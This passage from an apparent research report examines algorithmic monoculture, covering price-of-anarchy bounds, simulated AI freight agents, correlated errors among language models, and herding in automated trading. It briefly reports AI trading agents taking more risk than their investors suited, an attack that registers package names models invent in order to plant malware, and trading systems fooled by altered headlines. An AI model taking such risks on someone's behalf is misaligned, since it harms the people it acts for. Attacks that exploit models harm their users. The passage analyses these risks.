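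Hedden and Raghavan next reply that firms can choose their algorithm, whereas Peng and Garg's model imposes the monoculture on them. They argue that if a firm could profit from new information that the common algorithm lacks, it would get that information. Here they rely on *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), which derives a limit on the possible loss. The paper generalizes the two-firm model, which Jon Kleinberg co-developed, to any number of firms, each with its own menu of private and shared rankings. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by switching alone. The price of anarchy is the highest total value the firms could achieve divided by their total in the worst equilibrium, and the paper proves that it is at most 2.

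The proof compares an equilibrium with the best possible arrangement. If at least half of the value in the best arrangement comes from applicants whom other firms would have hired earlier in the equilibrium, those applicants already have jobs in the equilibrium, so it achieves at least half the best total. Otherwise, more than half of the value comes from applicants who would still be available to the firms that hire them in the best arrangement. Each firm could get at least as good an applicant, on average, by switching alone to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be earning more than half the best total.

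Hedden and Raghavan describe the possible harm as modest, but a factor of 2 means the industry could lose half the achievable value. They note that the ratio can be much smaller outside pathological cases, and in the hiring example above it is only about 1.03. To show that the limit cannot be lowered, Kleinberg and colleagues use a contrived case in which there are two valuable applicants among a huge number of worthless ones, and firms must choose between two shared rankings. One always puts the best applicant first but orders the rest at random, while the other always places both valuable applicants high enough to be hired. The firms all choose the first ranking and lose almost half the value. Both rankings are shared, so this loss comes from choosing the wrong common source and does not involve private judgement.

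The hiring example also shows a weakness in the argument that firms will seek new information whenever it is useful. Firms look for independent information when they can keep the benefit, and in this example they can't. If both firms are using the algorithm and one goes back to its private ranking, their combined gain rises by about 5, but the firm that switched loses about 0.4 and its rival gains more than the whole increase.

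The bound has two further limits that matter for industry. It assumes that no choice is worth less than zero, but a factory can lose money for years. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allow negative values, they can construct cases in which adopting the algorithm turns a positive total into a negative one, a loss that a ratio no longer describes. The bound also requires every ranking to be "stochastically consistent", meaning that for any two applicants, whatever the positions of the others, the ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. Normal noise satisfies this, but a systematic bias can violate it. If the right order can be as little as 0.8 times as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises to about 2.6, and at 0.5 times it rises to 5. With no limit on the violation, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A shared planner that consistently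 overrated sites in one region could therefore do more harm than the bound of 2 allows.

### Combining the separate judgements

Hedden and Raghavan also reply that a monoculture need not discard the information in a polyculture. A vendor could combine several models into one prediction, called an ensemble, and give it to every firm. At worst, the ensemble could copy what the polyculture would have done. It can often do better, because it can use all the firms' estimates in each decision, while a polyculture uses only one.

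Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate had normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate per candidate. In the polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, and in the ensemble monoculture, all firms used the average of those separate estimates. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each, and in another, firms with ten jobs each hired at the same time. Over 1,000 runs for each number of firms, firms in the ensemble monoculture always hired the best candidates on average. Hires in the polyculture were nearly as good, and those in the ordinary monoculture were somewhat worse.

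This ranking follows partly from assuming that the firms' errors are independent, which Hedden and Raghavan criticise monoculture's critics for doing in their own models. With 25 firms, averaging independent estimates cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.1, so the ensemble is far more accurate than the single algorithm it replaces. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the noise would fall only to about 0.29. Correlated errors would also reduce the polyculture's advantage over the ordinary monoculture, so the ensemble might still come first, but all three systems would be closer together.

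Such an ensemble would also be hard to build, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. The central designer might have to reproduce the work of every separate decision-maker, and some sources of information may add too little to be worth the effort. In manufacturing, the most useful information is often in a firm's own order book, which it may not want to give to a system that its competitors also use. Firms would also have less reason to maintain their own forecasts once they could all buy the combined one, so the ensemble would gradually lose the independent judgements that made it accurate. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may instead be that it explores too few new options.

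### AI agents choosing freight carriers

In all these models, firms choose once and the market does not react. Ezaki and colleagues simulated a market in which firms choose repeatedly and prices respond. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to ship, chose among twenty trucking carriers every day for thirty days. The agents used small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each had a stated priority, such as low cost or reliability, and ranked three carriers. Its load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room, or went unserved if all three were full. The carriers' total capacity was 1.3 times expected demand, and those that attracted more demand than they could serve raised their prices the next day. The study covers 226 simulated markets and about 190,000 choices.

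Many agents preferred the same carrier from the start. In the standard condition, with OpenAI's model and all twenty carriers on the list, the most popular carrier got between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run. The favourite, a cheap carrier with a good record, stayed the same when the researchers changed the AI model but kept the same set of carriers. Carriers could handle only 27 to 70 tons a day, and a single load could weigh 30 tons, so most of the agents that wanted the favourite had to use another carrier.

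The market then partly reversed this concentration. The three most popular carriers had 79% of first choices on day one, but their share settled at about 42%, compared with 18% if agents had chosen at random. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum allowed within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Agents who could not get the favourite, or would not pay for it, tried cheap carriers with no ratings, and some of these turned out to be good. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost its position later but ended up with a similar share. They conclude that demand spread out mostly because of the capacity limit, and that prices mainly affected how quickly this happened. The adjustment left customers worse off, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and their gain from shipping halved.

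The researchers also had all fifty customers rank carriers by one fixed formula based on price, rating, capacity and specialty, which is closer to a single shared planner. With all twenty carriers on the list, only 23% of loads got a truck, compared with about 90% with the AI agents. The agents' different priorities and varied answers evidently prevented much of the harm.

The most effective remedy was to show each agent how much capacity every carrier had left that day, which required no change to the models. The top three carriers' share fell to 29%, from an average of 46% in a larger set of runs without this information. The customers' gain roughly doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit shipped, mainly because far fewer loads went unserved. Shorter lists of carriers also helped with two of the three companies' models. With OpenAI's, concentration stayed low when each agent saw ten carriers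 or fewer and rose sharply at fifteen.

A buildout would probably correct itself more slowly. In the simulation, a refused load went to another carrier the same day, and every customer chose again the next morning. A firm that learns its preferred transformer maker is full may already have bought land and signed contracts around the expected delivery date, and it might not place another such order for years. The simulated market was also simpler than real freight, because carriers did not plan ahead and their reliability had no effect on whether goods arrived.

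Splitting the customers among the three AI companies' models made little difference. The top three carriers' share was 41%, compared with 46% when every customer used OpenAI's model, and with only five runs the difference could be chance. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the models agreeing on the favourite carrier. All fifty agents also had the same prompt template, apart from their priorities, so the first-day agreement is best read as an upper limit. Firms that wrote their own instructions and used their own data might disagree more, even if they all used the same model.

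## Do AI models from different developers make the same mistakes?

The transformer makers might try to get the accuracy of an AI model without all relying on the same one. Suppose three AI developers each supply a model to firms with a third of the industry's capacity. Each model has a 5% error, which all the firms using it share. If the three models' errors are independent, the industry's error is 2.9%, compared with 5% under a single model, and the chance of overbuilding by more than 10% drops from 2.3% to about 0.03%. If the three models make the same mistakes, using different developers doesn't reduce the error or the chance of overbuilding.

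Researchers have measured how similar AI models' errors are when they answer exam questions, forecast news events and judge text. Nobody appears to have measured this for forecasts of industrial demand, so any figure for the transformer makers is inferred from other tasks.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in pairs. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

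The study compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time on HELM, where each question has three wrong options, and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

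Even unrelated models can match more often than chance, though, because wrong options are rarely equally likely to be chosen. If one of three wrong options attracts 60% of wrong answers and the others 20% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same option 44% of the time. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong on the same question, which is a large part of ρ.

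A third dataset gives a figure closer to ρ. Twenty models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers measured how the scores differed from their own ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since fit is a matter of opinion and a rater's unusual judgement would count as an error by every model.

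Kim and colleagues looked for features that predict agreement. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement, and having the same base architecture added about 8. On HELM, the same developer added only 2 points, and on the résumés its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models from different companies would be expected to share 60% of their wrong answers if both had average accuracy, but 74% if both were one standard deviation above it. A firm that avoids its competitors' developer but still wants one of the best models may therefore gain little independence.

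Some pairs of models made similar mistakes for no apparent reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who chose both models for variety would have seen almost no difference between their answers to those questions.

The researchers also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got no interview. But in a simulated job market, employers hired the best people when each used the latest model from one of several companies. Although these models were more alike than a random selection, their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

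### Forecasts of events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the source of the 0.77 correlation mentioned earlier, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by having them forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The error is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a 70% forecast has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. Their errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and ρ doesn't capture this shared bias.

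The questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The study treated an answer as probably leaked if all three models got it right with more than 95% confidence, which applied to 27% of questions. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78. This check misses questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen, but leakage does not seem to explain the result. A bigger limitation is that all three models are several generations behind the newest systems.

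The correlation of 0.77 does not establish that AI models are unusually alike. Forecasters who have nothing in common can also have errors this highly correlated, because the same outcome enters both errors. For example, if two people guess independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about events that happen half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3, a range from other research, as typical for people, but the economists' errors described earlier had correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

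It still shows that averaging the three forecasts gains little. Much of their shared error was probably avoidable, since the Metaculus community's mean squared error was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161. However, people could follow the news while a question was open, but the models received only its title and background.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions. The predictions of xAI's Grok 4 differed more, as did those of an open OpenAI model that the researchers had trained further on forecasting questions. The researchers tried every permitted way to combine five forecasts from these models. The best combination used the specially trained model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each. They scored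 forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok was only the third-best forecaster alone. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

These results suggest that some developers' models add independent information, and that a firm could produce some itself by training a model on its own problem. However, Aitchison and colleagues measured the similarity of the models' predictions, not of their errors. They gave no confidence intervals and consider the ranking of the models more reliable than the exact scores.

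### Copies of one model

Firms that ask the same language model the same question can make different errors, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Begin and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate in four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Zhipu. Between separate runs of the same model, the average correlation was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Meta's Llama to 0.83 for Mistral's model. At 0.68, ten agents using the same model count as about 1.4 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents using different models would count as about 2.2. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may make errors look more alike than usual.

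Changing the instructions reduced the correlation nearly as much as changing the model. When ten copies of Llama received different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between them fell from 0.60 to 0.44. But if a planning vendor sends the same figure to all its customers, even the random variation between runs disappears and the correlation is 1.

### The newest models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two answers to a request. These seem to be the most recent models for which error correlations are available. On 400 pairs of answers from one test, the three models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a second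 test, about the safety of answers, accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Five small open models had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.29 on the same tests.

On the first test, errors by leading models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But adding worse models can make a group more independent without making its decisions more accurate. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the second test, the larger group did better, with 71% compared with 68%.

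Programmers often install ready-made software packages by name, and AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined nearly 200,000 responses from five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 104 non-existent package names that all five had invented. An attacker who registers one of these names can fill the package with malware, and may then reach users of all five models.

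*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from what the task required. The deviations of most models had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12. In the Metaculus study, older versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. So a low correlation between two developers' models on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a low correlation on another.

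The measured correlations would have these effects if they applied to the three developers who supply the transformer makers:

| Source of the correlation | ρ | Effective number of models, out of three | Industry's error | Chance of overbuilding by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 0 | 3 | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| Small models, misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 1.7 | 3.9% | 0.5% |
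| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judging answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, news events (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 1 | 5.0% | 2.3% |

Using three developers would still be worthwhile in every case but the last, provided their models were equally accurate. At ρ = 0.56, it would cut the chance of a large overbuild by more than half, but that chance would still be about 30 times as high as with independent models.

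### Why would separately built models err alike?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* proposes three causes of shared mistakes but does not test them. Developers train their models on similar public text, adjust them in similar ways to produce answers that people like, and build them on the same basic design, a type of neural network called the transformer.

The public text may also pass on human biases. In the same study, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus misjudged topics in much the same pattern as the AI models, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation is based on only five topics and could be due to chance. If it is real, a firm that went back to human forecasters would not escape the shared bias.

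Two experiments on the second cause appear to conflict. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimization, a training step that makes a model favour the kind of answer that a person or another AI preferred. The correlation between separate runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. They conclude that this step drives monoculture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that the average correlation among three small models fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, after a different form of this training.

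The first experiment compared a model with itself, and a model that gives more consistent answers repeats its mistakes more often. The second mainly compared different models, which is closer to the situation of an industry that buys from several developers. But the training in the second experiment was brief, used only about 200 examples and started from three models, so the experiment cannot rule out that the much heavier training of commercial models makes them more alike.

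### How alike should independent models be?

A more basic objection is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that two models each get 5% of the easy questions in a test wrong and 75% of the hard ones, that half the questions are of each kind, and that the models' errors are independent within each kind. Each model is then wrong on 40% of the whole test. If their errors were also independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 16% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on about 28%, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.51, although neither model has influenced the other and they may share no training data.

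In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied this reasoning to the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, whose study Garg also worked on. They used a standard method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and from these predicted how often each model should be right. They then measured how much more the models agreed than these predictions implied. Once they accounted for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

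The researchers do not conclude that the HELM models are independent, because their method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models fail the same questions because they share a weakness, the method attributes those failures to the questions' difficulty. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training, the models seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models that got different questions right. The same happened with 40 closely related statistical models that predicted incomes.

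Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline is complex enough to make the models look independent. They recommend that researchers decide in advance what the baseline should explain, compare several reasonable baselines, and investigate why the results differ. In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two groups that roughly matched who had built the models and from what. Differences in skill did not explain the groups, and the researchers conclude that some monoculture exists in this data.

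*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also adjusted for question difficulty. The correlation between leading models stayed at 0.47 on the first test and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the second. But the adjustment measured difficulty by the small open models' errors, which had little in common with the leading models' errors, so it would have missed most questions that are hard only for leading models.

The choice of baseline matters less to the transformer makers than to researchers who want to explain why the models make similar errors. If all three models miss demand because it is hard to foresee, the industry overbuilds just as much as it would if the developers had copied one another, so the plain correlation is the right measure for estimating the size of the industry's error. The baseline matters when firms decide how to respond, because switching to a model with different training can reduce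 only the errors that come from shared training.

### Models that should differ but don't

Firms that compete for the same plant sites need different answers from their AI models. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can avoid one another's answers. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name something from a category, such as a city, a colour or a month. One group could give any valid answer, while the others had to either match or differ from an unseen partner's answer. The people could earn a dollar for succeeding, while the models were only told that there would be a reward.

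| How often two partners gave the same answer | Any answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one AI model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different AI models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models did respond to the instructions, and their written reasoning often mentioned the need to pick something obscure. But two copies tended to follow the same reasoning to the same obscure answer. Using different models removed most of the problem, though they still matched more than twice as often as people did. When told to differ, copies of Google's Gemma 3 matched 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11%. Asking a model to list many valid answers and then choose one at random also helped.

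These questions have no wrong answers, so the rates do not directly measure error. The data are also from November 2025, but they suggest that two firms should not rely on telling their AI planners to pick a site nobody else will want, especially if both use the same model.

### Forecasts of quantities

A planner forecasts quantities, such as the number of transformers that customers will order, and may not use a language model to do so. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) comes closest to the transformer makers' problem. It combines supply-chain forecasting models based on decision trees, which sort past cases by their features, with neural networks already trained on large amounts of sales data. According to the paper, the two kinds of model make different errors, so combining them makes forecasts steadier, especially when conditions change. But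 the paper compares methods rather than developers, and it also says that little is known about how well such pretrained networks work in manufacturing.

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States show that whether models share errors can depend heavily on their methods. Many research teams sent forecasts to a public hub, and *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) compared their errors from July 2020 to December 2022. The models fell into a few families, with error correlations often above 0.95 within a family but much weaker, and sometimes negative, between families. Combining the forecasts improved accuracy by 34%. The paper compares this with a theoretical 97% for 28 unbiased models with unrelated errors, but that figure appears to be the fall in variance. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, would fall by about 81%, so the shortfall is large but smaller than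 the paper suggests.

The transformer makers might therefore gain more from two different methods than from two developers who use the same one. But this would be hard for them to check, because a firm that forecasts four years ahead gets only two or three separate results in a decade. The COVID-19 teams learned within weeks how wrong their forecasts had been, and so built up a long record of errors to compare.

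## What does herding in automated trading show?

Financial markets are the best place to observe many automated decision-makers acting alike, because shared mistakes usually show up within days, whereas in manufacturing they may take years. Each trade also moves the price, and the new price can trigger more trades, an effect that averaging forecast errors leaves out.

### Copying, reacting alike and forced selling

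Investors may act alike because they copy one another, because they react the same way to one signal, or because other investors' sales push prices low enough to force them to sell too.

Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in 1992 that copying can make sense even for investors who don't care about their reputation. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to buy a share that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint that is right two times in three, and can see earlier investors' choices but not their hints. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The first investor follows their own hint. If the second makes the same choice, the third should make it too, even against their own hint, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The same is true for every later investor, so their choices add no information.

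Economists call this an information cascade, which differs from the cascades described earlier because nothing has to fail. In this example, the herd settles on the wrong choice about 29% of the time, however many investors join it. If 21 investors pooled their hints and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 6% of the time. Because the herd rests on so little information, a small amount of public news can reverse it.

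Investors can react alike without watching each other. If a thousand funds have a rule to sell when prices become twice as volatile, they will all sell on the same day. Investors who bought the same bonds because of the same credit ratings also reacted alike, and so would firms that followed one shared planner's forecast.

Forced selling spreads through prices, so a fund can suffer from it without knowing who else is selling. Hiding everyone's trades would prevent copying, but funds could still react to a common signal or sell after a loss.

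### How selling causes more selling

Suppose a fund has $25 million of its own money, borrows $175 million, and holds $200 million of shares. Its lender allows it to hold up to $8 of shares for each dollar of its own. If the shares fall by 1%, to $198 million, the fund has $23 million of its own after subtracting the debt. It may now hold only $184 million of shares, so it has to sell $14 million, or 7% of its original holdings.

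The sale pushes the price down a little further. Every other fund that owns the same shares loses money, and those at their borrowing limits have to sell as well. This lowers the price again, and the fund that sold first takes another loss. The loop stops when the forced sales become too small to move the price much or when buyers with spare cash decide the shares are cheap.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a simple case in which a fall in price triggers selling that lowers the price further. The loop gain, κ, is the size of the further fall as a fraction of the fall that triggered it. An initial fall of 1% leads to another of κ%, then κ²%, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−κ)%. The total fall is 2% if κ is 0.5 and 5% if κ is 0.8. If κ reaches 1, the fall has no limit. The gain rises with the share of the market that follows the selling rule, how much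 the rule sells after each fall, and how far each sale moves the price.

This version assumes that a sale twice as large moves the price twice as far. In practice, the effect is closer to the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much only doubles the fall. The loop then weakens as it grows, and in Kohli's main simulations the price falls were self-limiting.

One fund with such a rule does little harm. The danger comes when many funds hold the same shares, which is likely if they chose them in the same way.

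### August 2007

Quantitative funds choose investments with statistical models. Many of those that trade shares are market-neutral, meaning they buy some shares and sell short an equal value of others. Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If the whole market falls, the gain on the shares sold short should roughly cancel the loss on the shares bought.

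In the week of 6 August 2007, several of these funds suffered their worst losses ever, although the market was fairly calm for the first few days. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% for some of the most consistently profitable funds. A Goldman Sachs fund had lost over 30% in a week, and the bank's chief financial officer spoke of moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Such moves would be practically impossible if returns followed a normal distribution with the volatility assumed in the models.

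The funds did not publish their trades, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on more than 3,700 US stocks. Each day, it bought the stocks that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. They also calculated the returns of a fund that borrowed to hold $8 of positions for each dollar of its own capital.

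| Day in August 2007 | Simulated strategy, little borrowing | Simulated strategy, 8:1 borrowing | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With 8:1 borrowing, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept its positions through Friday would have finished the week down about 5.5%, but one that closed them on Thursday night would have been down about 24%.

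Khandani and Lo propose that the losses began when somebody rapidly sold off at least one large market-neutral portfolio. The seller may have been a firm that ran several strategies, had lost money on mortgage investments, and sold its shares because they were easiest to sell. Closing a market-neutral portfolio lowers the prices of the shares it had bought and raises the prices of those it had sold short. Any other fund with the same positions then loses on both sides. By Wednesday night, many funds had probably started to reduce their positions, by choice or because their lenders insisted, and these individually prudent decisions together caused Thursday's losses.

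Two patterns support this account. Share indices rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so investors were probably not selling shares in general. On Friday the strategy regained most of its losses, as one would expect if hurried selling had pushed prices away from their usual levels, but not if the funds' methods had permanently failed.

The funds held similar portfolios partly because they had looked for profitable patterns in the same historical data. Many also used standard risk models from a few vendors, such as MSCI/BARRA, Northfield and APT, which according to Khandani and Lo almost certainly gave them common exposures. Profits shrank as more money entered these strategies. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund had to borrow about four times as heavily to keep paying its investors as much. Crowding therefore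 strengthened the selling loop through both shared holdings and debt.

In August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was nearing collapse, the same strategy had lost little money. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms then combined bond trading with market-neutral share trading, and that those who traded shares this way had less money and less debt.

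The funds could have lost money in August 2007 even if their forecasts were right. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, the others lose money, whatever the merits of the strategy. The losses in August 2007 depended on how far the funds' holdings overlapped, which error correlation (ρ) doesn't measure. Two planners could likewise make small, unrelated errors and still choose the same supplier.

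Much of this remains inference. Khandani and Lo had no records from the funds or their lenders, and they estimated the 8:1 borrowing from the fall in returns. They couldn't tell whether the first sale was forced or whether several managers had separately decided to take less risk, without realising how many others held the same shares.

Khandani and Lo (2011) revised the timing in a follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, using data on individual transactions. They found signs of a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, a day before the large losses in the table, which lasted from the opening of trading until one o'clock. From 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also withdrew some of their money. Funds had probably been reducing their positions since July, and there was evidence that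 they continued until the end of the year. These findings make a single sudden sale less likely as the whole explanation, but they still point to similar portfolios and forced or hurried selling.

### Different programs can also form a loop

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, attribute this "flash crash" to similar trading programs that all responded the same way to one large sell order. The 2010 joint report by US regulators describes a more varied group of programs. One investor's program sold share-index futures at a fixed percentage of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly traded them back and forth with each other. This increased the volume, so the investor's program sold even faster.

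The flash crash is therefore weak evidence about monoculture. It shows that different programs can also be unstable if the output of one is an input to another. Meng and Chen argue that their model fits the crash because it amplifies a shock by about 30%. But they put the original shock at 3–5% and the fall in share indices at 6–10%, about double.

### AI investors in an experiment

Most automated trading in 2007 and 2010 followed rules that people had written. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, uses simulations to study how AI agents might behave. Each agent owned shares in an investment fund and decided whether to redeem them (hand them back for cash). An agent that redeemed got a small but certain return, while one that stayed could end up with nothing if the fund failed. When the economy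 is neither strong nor weak, an agent should stay if it expects the others to stay, and redeem if it expects them to redeem.

Some agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. These agents all redeemed, even when the economy was strong and they would have done better to stay. Each time the fund failed during training, the estimated value of staying fell. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, because someone burnt by a stove may avoid even cold stoves and so never learn that most are safe.

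Other agents were language models that reasoned from a written description of the situation. None of them redeemed when the economy was strong. In a middling economy, copies of the same model with the same instructions had different expectations of what the others would do, and only some redeemed. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' expectations became more alike and they made the same choice. The same information had no effect on the Q-learning agents.

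Sharing a learning method and a set of rewards was enough to make all the Q-learning agents commit the same mistake. The language models avoided it because they did not learn from past payoffs. Their disagreement at middling levels made redemptions harder to predict. It arose because they had no reason to choose one expectation over another, so it lacked the value of disagreement based on different information. The experiment was a highly simplified game, so it is better evidence of how learning methods differ than of how often real funds would face a run.

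### Have investors' portfolios become more alike?

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, by Meng and Chen, describes a 42% rise in the similarity of simulated portfolios between 2013 and 2024. They adjusted the simulation to match patterns in 99.5 million holdings that large investors reported to the US financial regulator. A widely repeated estimate that profitable trading signals now lose half their value in 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI, also comes from their model. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, makes a stronger claim, that Meng and Chen studied nearly one million fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more similar as the use of AI spread.

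In a companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) report using the actual filings from 10,957 investment managers to compare how widely returns varied within a group of managers in calm and stressful periods. Among managers who didn't use AI, returns were 1.41 times as spread out in stressful periods. Among those who did, the ratio was 1.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Meng and Chen take this as a sign that AI users make similar errors in good times and bad. However, the data are quarterly and cover few crises, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

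They also estimate that about 70% of institutions use AI, but they infer this from the growing similarity of portfolios, so the estimate can't serve as separate evidence that AI caused the similarity. Portfolios could also have become more alike because more investors copied share indices or used the same risk models, as they did before 2007.

Two experiments in the Bloomberg report are more directly relevant to shared errors. Bell, Haghani and White gave four popular AI models newspaper front pages in advance and had them bet on shares and government bonds. All four took far more risk than suited the investor they were acting for, so using several models would not remove this bias. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov built ten trading systems on language models and fooled all ten with tiny changes to news headlines, such as replacing letters with near-identical characters. According to the report,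 no study has yet proved that AI makes markets more fragile.

### Crowding and synchronised selling

Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers separates the effect of similar opinions from that of similar selling rules. Each client has an agent that forms opinions about 20 US stocks, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models, but Kohli set the correlation between their opinions to match measurements from real models. Clients are split among AI providers by actual market share, with one provider having about 80% of consumer use.

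The agents provide the equivalent of only about two independent opinions, however many clients there are. Even if a very large number of providers shared the market equally, this number would rise only to about 3.5, because different providers' models also give correlated answers. Correlated forecasts limit the effective number of planners in the same way.

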